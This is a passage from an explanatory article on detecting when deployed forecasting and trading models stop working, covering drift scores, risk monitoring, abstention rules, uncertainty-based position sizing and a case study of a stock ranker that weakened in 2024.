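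The weekend failure came mostly from Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. When Bishi and colleagues trained another network, Graph WaveNet, only on weekends, its average weekend error was 15.6 vehicles, compared with 29.3 when they trained it on the same amount of weekday data. A model that has learned only weekday patterns forecasts Saturday traffic badly, even though the number of vehicles is unremarkable.

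This evidence comes from roads, which have strong daily cycles and no competitors who copy a good forecast. It shows that distance can be a poor guide to harm, but this may not hold in markets. In finance, a volatility index also failed to predict when one stock-ranking model would go wrong. However, an earlier study cited in the roads paper found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and model error across separate datasets. Distance may therefore be more useful when a firm takes a model to an entirely different market than when it ranks conditions within one market.

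### Why some models ignore level and scale

Both forecasting models normalize each window of data before they use it. If m(x) is the window's mean, s(x) is its standard deviation and g is the network, the forecast is

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), so the network's input is

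(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

This is the same input as before, so the network's output is also the same. Reversing the normalization gives

f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

If traffic rises by b everywhere, the forecast and the outcome both rise by b, so the error does not change. But the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is b, which can be arbitrarily large. If traffic doubles, the error also doubles, but the percentage error stays the same.

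Suppose a model of this kind forecasts the VIX from three closes, and it forecasts 15 after closes of 10, 12 and 14. Closes of 40, 48 and 56 are four times as high, so it forecasts 60. The two windows are 36 points apart on average, enough for a raw distance score to signal a crisis, but the network's input is identical. Whether 60 is a good forecast depends on whether a VIX near 50 behaves like a VIX near 12 on a larger scale, which the proof does not guarantee.

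Trading models share this property if they rescale their inputs over a recent window. Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, for example, describe classifiers for metal futures whose price and volume inputs have the form

(x − lowest value in 10 days) / (highest value in 10 days − lowest value in 10 days)

Adding a constant to the whole window or multiplying it by a positive number also makes no difference here. A change that affects all shares equally has no effect on a model that ranks them against each other each day. But a model that takes the VIX itself as an input, or rescales inputs with fixed averages from the training data, can still be affected by changes in level.

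A firm with a normalizing model should therefore compute at least one score on the inputs as the network receives them. This is not enough on its own, because in the traffic study, distances computed on normalized data predicted harm no better than distances computed on raw data. The firm also needs to monitor scale separately, because its profits and losses still depend on the size of market moves. If volatility quadruples and positions stay the same size, each wrong forecast costs about four times as much. To address this, Chalkidis and Savani made positions inversely proportional to the average size of recent daily moves.

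### Monitoring the errors themselves

If distance is a poor guide to harm, the firm can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They define risk as the model's expected loss, such as the share of its forecasts that are wrong, and raise an alarm when

lower bound on live risk > upper bound on risk before deployment + tolerance

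The upper bound comes from held-out data. The lower bound changes as live results come in and is valid at all times simultaneously, so the firm can check it daily. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This limit holds however the live data drift, provided the observations are independent.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on altered ones, with a tolerated drop in accuracy of ten percentage points. Of the alterations tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would barely notice it. In another experiment, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently harmed photograph classification enough to raise the alarm.

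This method is slow in markets. Suppose a model forecasts the market's direction correctly on 53% of 1,000 held-out days and 47% of live days, so its error rate has risen by six points. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, a standard formula gives the held-out figure a margin of error of 4.3 points. To confirm the rise, the live figure must then be accurate to within 1.7 points, which takes about 6,300 days, or 25 years of trading, even before allowing for daily checks. Tighter formulas exist, but they help most when errors are rare, and a market forecaster is wrong nearly as often as it is right. A model that makes independent forecasts every minute would produce 6,300 forecasts in about 16 trading days.

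The method also requires losses to have a known limit, and Podkopaev and Ramdas say financial losses may not have one. The firm can count right and wrong forecasts instead, but then a 20% loss counts the same as a 1% loss.

When conditions keep changing, the live risk is an average over the model's whole deployment, so it responds slowly to a recent rise in errors. If the error rate rises by ten points after 1,000 normal days, the average takes another 1,000 days to rise by five. The firm can avoid this delay by starting a new test every day, but then, as with CUSUM, false alarms will eventually occur. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting test, of the kind used to detect drift, for the same purpose.

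### Waiting for the outcome

In machine learning, a forecast's label is its true outcome. The label for a 20-day forecast arrives only after 20 trading days. The label for a forecast made on 2 March 2020 arrived on 30 March, two weeks after the S&P 500's 12% fall. By then the model had made 20 more forecasts, and the firm might have traded on all of them.

Overlapping forecast periods make the delay worse. Periods that start on successive days share 19 of their 20 days, so a year of daily forecasts contains only about 13 independent outcomes.

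The firm can value its positions every day, so it can see losses before the 20 days are up. A heavy loss after five days is evidence against the forecast, but it is noisy because the price could still recover. It therefore makes sense to monitor daily profit as well as completed forecasts.

### Estimating errors without labels

Several methods try to fill the gap with estimates. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a study from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error from its inputs. They then proceed as follows:

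1. On labelled data, they choose one cut-off for a large true error and another for a large predicted error. At most 20% of the observations that the second model flags may have small true errors.
2. Among the pairs of cut-offs that meet this condition, they keep the pair that catches the most large errors.
3. On live data, they track the share of observations flagged and raise an alarm when it rises significantly.

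They track this share because it only requires the second model to rank observations roughly. In their tests on tabular data, the second model explained 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

For these tests, the team removed most of the training examples of one kind, such as those with high values of one feature, so that the main model would be weak on them. They then added examples of that kind to the live data. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. In a more natural test, the team used US census data to train classifiers to predict income in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. The method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 1.9% of its alarms were false.

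The guarantee against false alarms assumes that harmless observations with large predicted errors do not become more common. Suppose the second model flags 10% of days in the labelled data, and the trading model did fine on a fifth of them, or 2% of all days. If the second model later flags 25% of live days, the method still subtracts 2 percentage points and counts the other 23 as real errors. But most of the increase could come from volatile markets in which the trading model works well, and then the alarm would be false.

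Concept drift causes the opposite mistake, because the predicted error depends only on the inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They sample many versions of a network's final layer, measure how often the predictions of the most divergent version differ from the main model's, and raise an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with held-out data. This method can ignore shifts where all the versions still make the same predictions, but it has the same weakness under concept drift, because those predictions can all rest on a relation that no longer holds.

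*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many guessed ones. The method measures the model's average error against the guessed labels, then corrects it using the labelled examples, by the average difference between the errors measured against true and guessed labels. This removes the bias however bad the guesses are, as long as both groups of examples come from the same conditions. Trading has enough labels, but they arrive late. A firm making 20-day forecasts has no labels for the forecasts it made in the past 20 days, so the correction would come from older conditions, which might no longer apply.

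### Behaviour as an early warning

Copy trading provides a real-money test of whether alarms predict losses. Followers automatically copy a lead trader's positions, so they lose money when that trader does. Some risk controls depend on a trader's behaviour deteriorating before the account does. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) checked whether this happens on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange where each account's trades are public.

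Peng defined a blow-up as a fall of more than 70% from an account's peak, with no recovery to 80% of the peak within 30 days and at least half the fall caused by trading losses. The last condition was needed because 65% of the large falls were withdrawals. An earlier version of the study counted some withdrawals as blow-ups and reported a usable detector.

The warning signs were unusually high leverage (borrowing relative to the account's size), adding to losing positions at high leverage, and abandoning stop-loss orders. Of 2,477 blow-ups, 69% had none of these signs. In just 9% of cases, behaviour changed before the account had fallen 10% from its peak, with a median lead of 13 days. Among all accounts where Peng could date both events, behaviour typically changed eight days after the fall.

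Peng also built a sequential detector that combined measures of exposure, discipline and emotional trading. Peng fixed its settings in advance and tested it once on 1,394 new accounts. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. The table compares it with three simpler rules.

| Rule | Blow-ups flagged early | Stable accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Leverage above the trader's own 90th percentile | 10.5% | 7.4% |
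| Losses accelerating | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Leverage rising while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The detector flagged stable accounts more often than accounts about to blow up. Peng concludes that a plain stop on the account's value triggers at least as early as the detector. This is convincing for sudden blow-ups, which gave no other signal, but the comparison of false alarms does not include such a stop. The study covers one exchange over 11 months and estimates leverage crudely, and a trader's behaviour differs from a model's inputs. A firm can still use the study's design to test whether a drift alarm goes off before a simple loss limit would.

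### How many alarms are right

Most of a good detector's alarms can be false if failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 5% of days, and the detector flags 80% of those days and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 days, it flags 40 of the 50 failing days and 95 of the 950 working days. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 80/10 = 8, from 1:19 to 8:19, which raises the chance of failure from 5% to about 30%. The leverage rule in the copy-trading study multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so it would raise the same 5% chance to about 7%. A rule that stops trading above the 90th percentile of turbulence flags about a tenth of days, regardless of how often failures occur. If failures occur on 5% of days, at most half of its alarms can be right.

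A failing day here is one when the model's forecasts have stopped working, which is different from a losing day. A strategy with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 loses money on about 47% of days even when it works. Failing days are therefore hard to count, and the firm may have to define failure over weeks or by losses beyond a set limit.

### When stopping pays

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. Suppose the model gains 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on a working day and loses 30 on a failing day, and stopping for the day costs 2. If the chance of failure is p, trading earns 5(1 − p) − 30p on average, and stopping earns −2. Stopping is better when

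−2 > 5(1 − p) − 30p

which means

p > (5 + 2) / (5 + 30) = 20%

The numerator is what the firm gives up by stopping on a day when the model works, and the denominator adds the gain on such a day to the loss on a day when the model fails. The detector's alarms are right 30% of the time, which is often enough for stopping at every alarm to pay. Over 1,000 days, the firm saves 28 basis points on each of 40 days when the model fails and gives up 7 on each of 95 days when it works, for a net gain of 455. If the model failed on only 2% of days, 14% of alarms would be right, and stopping at every alarm would cost a net 238 basis points.

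An average of 30% does not mean that every alarm is worth obeying. Suppose the 1,000 days divide by OOD score like this:

| Score | Days | Failing days | Chance of failure | Net gain from stopping (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60 | 30 | 50% | +630 |
| High | 75 | 10 | 13% | −175 |
| Ordinary | 865 | 10 | 1.2% | −5,705 |

The detector flags days with high or very high scores. The firm would do better to raise the threshold and stop only on the 60 days with very high scores, even though it would then catch 30 failing days instead of 40. The right threshold is the score at which an individual day's chance of failure reaches 20%.

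The 20% limit depends on the average loss and the switching cost. If the average loss on a failing day is 60 basis points, the limit falls to 11%. If instead the firm pays the switching cost once for a ten-day stop, the cost is 0.2 basis points a day and the limit is 15%. The average loss is the hardest figure to estimate because returns have fat tails, and one crash could change the estimate greatly.

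The detector's accuracy is uncertain too. If the firm has only ten past failures and the detector caught eight, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If failures occur on 5% of days and false alarms on 10% of the rest, between 19% and 34% of alarms would be right. That range includes the 20% limit, so the firm could not be sure that stopping saves money. If all ten failures came from the same crisis, the evidence would be weaker still.

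### Chow's rule

The same reasoning applies to single forecasts. C. K. Chow published the rule for declining to answer in 1970, and Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, summarize it: predict the most probable class only when confidence in it is high enough. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c, then a model whose best answer has probability q should abstain when

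1 − q > c

For a trader who bets on whether a price will rise or fall, let the typical move be M and the cost of the trade be k. The expected profit is qM − (1 − q)M − k, which is positive when

q > ½ + k / 2M

If the typical move is 10 basis points and a trade costs 1, the model should trade only when it is more than 55% confident of the direction. This threshold is optimal if the model's probabilities are right, but they are least likely to be right on unfamiliar inputs.

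Raising the required confidence lowers coverage, the share of inputs on which the model makes a forecast. It should also lower the selective risk, which is the average loss on the forecasts that remain:

selective risk = average of (loss × g) / coverage

where g is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. Abstaining on everything would remove the risk and the profit together, so the firm has to choose a point between the two extremes.

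### Abstaining in trading

Chalkidis and Savani tested confidence thresholds on gold, copper, palladium, platinum and silver futures from 2011 to 2019. Four kinds of model forecast whether each price would rise or fall in the next 30 minutes, using four sets of features. An algorithm ranked past forecasts by confidence and searched for thresholds that would keep the error rate below a target with 99.9% probability if the data were independent.

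Abstaining raised accuracy for all 16 combinations of model and features, with coverage between 37% and 63%. The table shows the results for one set of features, containing returns, volume and moving averages. The Sharpe ratios assume a trading cost of 0.3 ticks per contract, where a tick is the smallest possible price change.

| Model | Accuracy, always trading | Accuracy, abstaining | Coverage | Sharpe ratio, always trading | Sharpe ratio, abstaining |
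|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.5% | 55.8% | 48% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 52.1% | 54.0% | 57% | −0.61 | −0.57 |
| Feed-forward network | 53.2% | 55.4% | 45% | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| LSTM (a network with memory) | 53.5% | 55.8% | 48% | −0.67 | −0.81 |

Logistic regression and the LSTM were within a percentage point of each other in both accuracy and coverage, but one made money and the other lost money. Accuracy counts every forecast equally, while profit depends on the size of the moves and how often the model trades.

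Abstaining improved the Sharpe ratio in 13 of the 16 combinations and raised the number of profitable strategies from two to seven. These counts overstate the skill involved, because a losing strategy also improves if it skips trades at random. Ignoring changes in trading costs, random skipping multiplies the Sharpe ratio by the square root of coverage, so a ratio of −0.61 at 57% coverage becomes −0.46. The random forest in the table did worse than that. By this rough estimate, abstaining beat random skipping in nine of the 16 combinations.

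Chalkidis and Savani also trained models with a third possible prediction, "flat", for small price moves. Abstaining improved all 16 of these strategies, but only four made money. The models usually traded again within two and a half hours, so they were skipping individual forecasts rather than stopping trading for whole crises. The data end before March 2020.

Trading much less often can raise the profit per trade while reducing the total. Nabar and Shroff (2023), in *Conservative Predictions on Noisy Financial Data*, trained three models in sequence on five-minute prices of Indian shares, with each later model trained on the examples that left the earlier ones unsure. The models sorted future returns into five equally common classes, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. On unseen days, a version built from decision trees raised accuracy from 27.3% to 37.5% by making predictions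 only 4.6% of the time. The average score per trade, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.33 to 0.72, but the total score fell from 4,840 to 574, before trading costs. A version built from ordinary neural networks gained almost nothing per trade.

The confident answers were right 79.8% of the time on the training data, more than twice as often as on the unseen days. A threshold set on training data would therefore have been far too lenient. In a separate experiment with artificial prices, Nabar and Shroff trained models on clean data and tested them on noisy data. Abstaining did not help, because the models' confidence stayed high when the noise made their answers wrong.

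Other measures of uncertainty can also mislead. Inácio and colleagues tested rules for rejecting forecasts on monthly tourism figures. When they rejected the 40% of forecasts with the widest prediction intervals, estimated from recent errors, one model's average error rose from 0.288 to 0.325, so the rule rejected some of the better forecasts. Using a second model to predict errors from the shape of the recent data, after adjusting it on earlier tourism data, cut the average to 0.215. Before a firm uses any score to decide when to trade, it should plot its own strategy's profit after costs at each level of coverage on held-out periods.

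## Reducing position size

The stopping rule compares a full position with none. If only expected profit matters, a size in between is never the best choice, because half a position earns half the profit and costs half as much to close. Smaller positions make sense for a firm that also cares about risk, because doubling a position doubles the expected profit but quadruples the variance of that profit.

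### How far to shrink

Suppose an investor puts a share w of capital into a risky strategy and keeps the rest in cash. The strategy's expected return above cash is m, and g measures how much the investor dislikes risk. A mean-variance investor chooses the w that maximizes

w·m − (g/2)·w²·V

where V is the variance of the return. The slope of this expression is m − g·w·V, which is zero when w = m / (gV).

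If the investor knew the true expected return, V would be s², the square of the strategy's volatility. But m is only an estimate, and t is the standard deviation of the investor's uncertainty about it. The actual return can differ from m because of market noise or because m was wrong. If these errors are independent, their variances add up, so

w = m / (g(s² + t²))

Here s is the aleatoric uncertainty and t is the epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the position over one year for s = 15% and g = 3.

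| Expected return (m) | Uncertainty about it (t) | Position (share of capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 6% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.21 |

Even a very large uncertainty of ten percentage points around a 6% forecast cuts the position by less than a third, whereas lowering the forecast to 2% cuts it by two-thirds.

Over shorter periods, t matters even less. Over one day, the same uncertainty reduces the position only from 0.889 to 0.887, because a day's market noise is far larger than a day's share of the forecast error. A firm that sizes each day's position separately would therefore barely reduce its positions because of t, even though the forecast could be wrong in the same direction for months.

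An alarm should usually lower m as well. Suppose it raises the chance that the model has stopped working to two-thirds, and a failed model earns nothing on average. The expected return m then falls from 6% to 2%, and t rises to 2.8%. The position falls to 0.29, compared with 0.86 if only t had risen. Because lowering the forecast reduces the position much more than widening its error bars, the firm should mainly consider how much of the forecast it still believes.

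With g = 1 and no uncertainty about m, the formula gives the Kelly criterion, which chooses the position that maximizes long-run growth of capital. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls it fragile to estimation error and notes that most implementations use only a fraction of the Kelly position. In the example, the full Kelly position is 2.67 times capital. If the true expected return is 2% instead of 6%, that position loses about 2.7% a year relative to cash, while half that position gains about 0.7%.

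### Planning for the worst plausible forecast

The formula with t describes a Bayesian investor, who averages over the possible values of the expected return. *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* (Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, 2007) models an investor who is also averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. This investor puts a confidence interval around the estimated return and chooses the portfolio that does best if the worst value in the interval is true.

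With one risky asset and an interval of m ± c that lies above zero, the position is

w = (m − c) / (g·s²)

The ambiguity-averse investor holds nothing if the interval includes zero. For a forecast of 6% and an interval from 2% to 10%, the position is 0.30, the same as for a certain forecast of 2%. If the interval widens to between −4% and 16%, the position falls to zero, whereas the Bayesian investor with t = 10% still holds 0.62. The ambiguity-averse investor reacts more strongly because a wider interval lowers the return on which they base their position.

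Garlappi and colleagues found that portfolios chosen this way were more stable than classical and Bayesian ones and had a higher Sharpe ratio on later data. This is good evidence that caution helps with ordinary estimation error. It would help with drift only if the interval also widened when the market became unfamiliar. An ensemble gives a narrow interval when its members all make the same mistake.

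### Early tests of sizing by uncertainty

In *BDLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) used dropout sampling to size trades in five shares on the London Stock Exchange. Their network used order book data to estimate the probabilities that the price would rise, stay about the same or fall. They trained it on the first half of 2017, used the next three months to choose its settings and tested it on the last three.

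The software averaged the probabilities from 100 runs of each input. The strategy opened a trade only if one outcome had an average probability above 0.7. It then set the size by the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

- below 0.1, it traded 1.5 times the normal size;
- between 0.1 and 0.9, it traded the normal size;
- above 0.9, it traded half the normal size.

Charts of daily profit per share traded show higher returns for the strategies that used the probabilities, and the highest for the one that also used entropy, at a similar level of risk. These results don't show that the sizing helped, because the entropy strategy also used entropy to decide when to exit, and Zhang and colleagues found that the cut-off for larger trades hardly mattered. If they measured entropy with natural logarithms, it cannot exceed 0.82 when one outcome has a probability above 0.7, so no new trade would have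 been half size. The simulation assumed that every trade took place midway between the best bid and offer, with no trading costs.

*Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading* (Spears, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) separated sizing from the other decisions more cleanly. Eurodollar futures were contracts on short-term US dollar interest rates. Two kinds of neural network used the last 100 observations to predict the next small price change in nine of these contracts and the variance of that change. Dropout sampling added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

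The strategy traded only when the predicted change was at least 0.1 basis points, and set the position size to the predicted change divided by its variance. This is the mean-variance formula without g, which only scales all positions by the same factor. Spears and colleagues compared this strategy with always trading one unit and with using the volatility of recent prices in place of the model's uncertainty. They tested each month from August to December 2018 with models trained on earlier months. The table shows Sharpe ratios for the five months combined, before costs. The "full" versions also modelled how the contracts' errors move together.

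| Model | One unit | Recent volatility | Aleatoric uncertainty | Aleatoric and epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Simple network, full | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Complex network | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Complex network, full | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

Sizing by both kinds of uncertainty raised the ratio by 3% to 12% compared with trading one unit. For the complex network, nearly all of the gain came from aleatoric uncertainty. For the simple network, at least half came from epistemic uncertainty, but the whole gain was only 0.04. In all four versions, adding epistemic uncertainty changed the ratio by at most 0.03. Sizing improved results in 11 of 20 combinations of model and month, but worsened them in October for all four models. Spears and colleagues left out a strategy sized by epistemic uncertainty alone because estimates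 close to zero produced absurdly large positions.

Trading costs would have wiped out the profits. Every strategy tested with costs lost money by the time the cost reached 0.06 basis points per unit traded, while the typical gap between the best bid and offer was 0.5 basis points. The researchers suggest adding the method to a market-making strategy, which trades anyway.

Both studies are early results from a few months of one year, and neither tested a market unlike the training data.

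### Scaling by volatility

Many firms already shrink positions when volatility rises. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) uses a typical rule for gold futures:

position = the smaller of 2 and (target volatility / forecast volatility)

The volatility target is 15% a year, and the position limit of 2 prevents very large positions in quiet markets. For US shares, with the VIX as the volatility forecast, the rule gives a position of about 1 at the average VIX of 2013 to 2019 and 0.26 at the March 2020 average. It would have cut exposure by about three-quarters without using an OOD score.

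This rule is correct if the expected return rises in proportion to volatility, so that m = k·s and m / (g·s²) becomes k / (g·s). If the expected return stays the same when volatility doubles, the position should fall to a quarter instead of a half. If the expected return rises in proportion to variance, the position should not change.

Kritzman and Li found that risky assets earned much less in turbulent periods, which supports scaling positions down at those times. In three of the four Eurodollar test set-ups, however, scaling by recent volatility did worse than trading one unit. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) treats volatility scaling as a demanding benchmark, scaling each holding by its own recent volatility and deducting trading costs.

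Volatility scaling responds to changes in market volatility, not to model failure. If a predictor stops working in a calm market, the rule leaves the position unchanged. If volatility falls below anything in the training data, the rule increases the position even though the model was not trained on such conditions.

### A stock ranker that weakened in 2024

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) combined volatility scaling with a gate and a measure of uncertainty for each stock. The model, built from decision trees, ranked up to 100 AI-exposed US stocks by expected return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The strategy bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and sold short the ten lowest. Sanderink tested it on data from February 2016 to February 2025, refitting the model every month. Sanderink chose the settings using data up to 2023 and kept the data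 from 2024 onwards for a final test.

The daily rank correlation between the forecasts and the returns that followed averaged 0.072 up to 2023 and 0.010 afterwards, when leadership among AI stocks changed. The correlation turned slightly negative for forecasts over 60 and 90 days.

A second model predicted each stock's ranking error. If the ranker placed a stock at the 90th percentile and its return ranked at the 40th, the error was 0.5. Sanderink subtracted an estimate of unavoidable error, based on past errors, and treated the rest as epistemic uncertainty. In the final test, the most uncertain fifth of stocks had an average error of 0.427, compared with 0.253 for the least uncertain fifth, so the measure identified the less reliable forecasts.

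In a follow-up, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), Sanderink gave the error model two extra inputs that measure distance from the training data, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance, but its predictions did not improve. Sanderink's explanation is that the training set grew every month, so new inputs were rarely far from it.

### Why the best trades looked the most uncertain

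On a typical day, the rank correlation between a stock's uncertainty and the strength of its forecast, positive or negative, was 0.616. The main reason is geometric. A stock ranked in the middle can be wrong by at most 50 percentiles, but a stock ranked at the 95th can be wrong by 95. If returns were random, a forecast at percentile p, written as a fraction, would have an average error of

(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2

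which is 0.25 in the middle and 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Dividing each position by its uncertainty therefore takes the most money away from the strongest forecasts, where most of the strategy's profit should come from. When Sanderink tried this with a second ranking model, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.43.

But the geometry explains only part of the measure. After Sanderink removed the effect of rank in the follow-up, the correlation with forecast strength fell to 0.317, while the measure kept more than 90% of its association with actual errors.

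*When Alpha Breaks* recommends a cap instead. The strategy sizes positions by volatility, then applies the cap. Each day, it reduces a position by 30% if the stock is among the 15% with the highest uncertainty, and leaves the others unchanged.

### What the gate measured

The per-stock measure could not show when the whole model was failing. Its daily median, 90th percentile and spread separated good days from bad ones no better than guessing. Sanderink therefore added a gate, based mainly on the model's recent accuracy. The gate's score falls when the inputs drift or when a second model disagrees, and the strategy holds no positions when the score is below 0.2.

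The gate's health score had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.449 for a rule that flags the model as unreliable when the VIX is high. Recent accuracy alone reached 0.715, so monitoring drift and disagreement added only 0.006.

These figures make the gate look more predictive than it was. A day counted as "good" if the forecasts whose 20-day period had just ended were right on average. The gate averages the same kind of past results, which change slowly, so a high AUROC mostly reflects persistence. In the follow-up, Sanderink measured how well the health score identified days whose own forecasts would fail, and the AUROC was only 0.523.

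The 0.449 also understates how useful the VIX was. The median correlation between forecasts and the returns that followed was 0.182 on the third of days when the VIX was lowest relative to the past year, and 0.071 on the third when it was highest. This is some evidence for smaller positions in volatile markets.

At its chosen threshold, the gate kept the strategy out of the market on 47% of days. The model was working on 80% of the days when the gate allowed trading, compared with 66% of all days. But the model was also working on 527 of the 1,047 days when the gate stopped trading.

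The gate also closed too late to avoid the March 2024 losses. The model's forecasts were already failing that month, with an average correlation of −0.112, but the health score remained normal and the gate didn't close until April. The follow-up tests a quicker check, which compares forecasts with the first five days of returns instead of waiting for all 20. Of 21 failures without visible input drift, the quicker check detected 10 and the slower measure detected five. When both detected a failure, the quicker check typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

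### Which Sharpe ratio to believe

*When Alpha Breaks* reports two different sets of Sharpe ratios for its recommended policy. The abstract and main results table give 1.877 for the whole period and 0.925 from 2024 onward. The introduction and conclusion give 0.884 and 0.316, which appear in none of the tables. The follow-up repeats the table's results and adds that the figure for 2024 onward is based on five complete months, although the first paper says 14. The table below combines the two papers' results.

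| Policy | Sharpe ratio, whole period (90 months) | Sharpe ratio, from 2024 (5 months) | Maximum drawdown, March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade, equal sizes | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| Always trade, sized by volatility | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal sizes | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, sized by volatility | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, sized by adjusted uncertainty | 1.987 | 0.953 | 6.0% |
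| Gate, sized by volatility, with cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

The abstract's figure of 2.73 for the ranker is for the strategy without a gate over 109 months. The 90-month figure in the first row is the same by coincidence. The 109-month series has a ratio of 2.34 from 2024, but this is based on 14 months, so it is not comparable with the five-month figures.

Always trading had the highest Sharpe ratio in both periods. The gate cut the whole-period ratio from 2.73 to 1.93. Skipping 47% of months at random would have cut it to about 1.74, and the difference from 1.93 is well within the noise of 90 monthly returns. (The square-root rule for random skipping gives 1.98, but it is accurate only when the ratio per period is small.)

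The cap slightly lowered the Sharpe ratio over the whole period but raised it from 0.375 to 0.925 in the five months. A Sharpe ratio from five monthly returns has a standard error of about 1.5, so this improvement is very weak evidence that the cap helps. The maximum drawdowns come from only three monthly returns.

The case against sizing by uncertainty is also weaker than the text of *When Alpha Breaks* suggests. In the table, the gated policy with the highest ratios sized positions inversely to adjusted uncertainty, which is the uncertainty left after removing the part that forecast strength explains. The text gives the same method a ratio of −0.450 from 2024 and describes it as too noisy to use.

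Sanderink also tried shrinking all positions gradually as the gate's score fell. This reduced the crisis drawdown by about 60%, but the Sharpe ratio from 2024 was −0.34. The score recovered slowly, so positions stayed small during the rebound.

The ranker's accuracy and profits diverged because accuracy covers all the stocks while the strategy holds only 20, and because one month in the final test returned 64%. A gate based on accuracy can therefore stop a strategy that is making money. The test covers only one group of related stocks, so its results are hard to generalize. Sanderink also chose the list already knowing which companies had become important in AI and applied it back to 2016, which probably inflated the returns.

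The follow-up describes one live episode in paper trading. On 13 March 2026, the population stability index of a volatility input was 1.93, far above the alarm level of 0.2. The US announced broad tariffs on 2 April, and the correlation between forecasts and returns for the week of 6 April was −0.604. The system cut its positions to about 15% of normal by 13 April. From 30 March to 20 April, the strategy lost 13.7%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. The drift alarm came before the losses, but the system did not make the large cut until after the worst week. Sanderink treats the episode only as an illustration because it covers 15 trading days and some of the trading records were faulty.

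### When the score is noisy

A position that follows a score changes whenever the score does. Suppose noise makes t alternate daily between 0 and 10%, so the target in the first example alternates between 0.89 and 0.62 of capital. The firm then trades 0.27 of its capital every day, which costs 6.9% of capital a year at 10 basis points of the amount traded. The average position of 0.75 earns only 4.5% a year at an expected return of 6%, so the adjustments cost more than the strategy makes.

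*Large-Scale Portfolio Allocation Under Transaction Costs and Model Uncertainty* (2017) reports an extreme case in which a portfolio chosen without regard to transaction costs had an average turnover of 55.7% and lost 58.9% a year after costs. A portfolio that took costs into account had an average turnover of 0.19% and gained 5.4% a year. The two portfolios also used different estimates of risk, so costs may not explain the whole gap.

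The usual remedy is smoothing. *The impact of proportional transaction costs on systematically generated portfolios* (2019) proposes one method for rule-based portfolios. A simple version moves the position only part of the way to its target each day:

new position = old position + λ × (target − old position)

With λ = 0.1, the daily trade in the example falls from 0.27 to 0.014 of capital, and the annual cost falls from 6.9% to 0.4%. But when the target falls permanently, the position takes about seven trading days to move halfway to the new target, which is too slow for a crash like the one in March 2020.

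The firm can instead cut positions at once and rebuild them slowly. In the example, this costs 0.7% a year in trading and lowers expected return by another 0.7% a year, because the average position is about 0.63 instead of 0.75. Alternatively, the firm can ignore small changes in the target. If it trades only when the target is more than 0.3 away from its current position, noise causes no trading costs in this example, but the firm also ignores a real fall from 0.89 to 0.62.

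## Halting, closing positions or switching to a fallback policy

A firm that shrinks its positions still relies on the model to decide which way to trade. If it no longer trusts the model at all, it needs a stronger response. Traders use "halting" to mean several such responses, each of which leaves the firm with different risks.

| Response | What it prevents | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open no new positions | Further bets on the model's forecasts | Everything the firm already holds |
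| Cancel resting orders (those waiting in the order book) | Trades at out-of-date prices | Existing positions, with fewer ways to reduce them |
| Hedge | Losses from broad market moves | Moves that the hedge doesn't match |
| Flatten | Further losses on the positions | The cost of selling and of missing a recovery |
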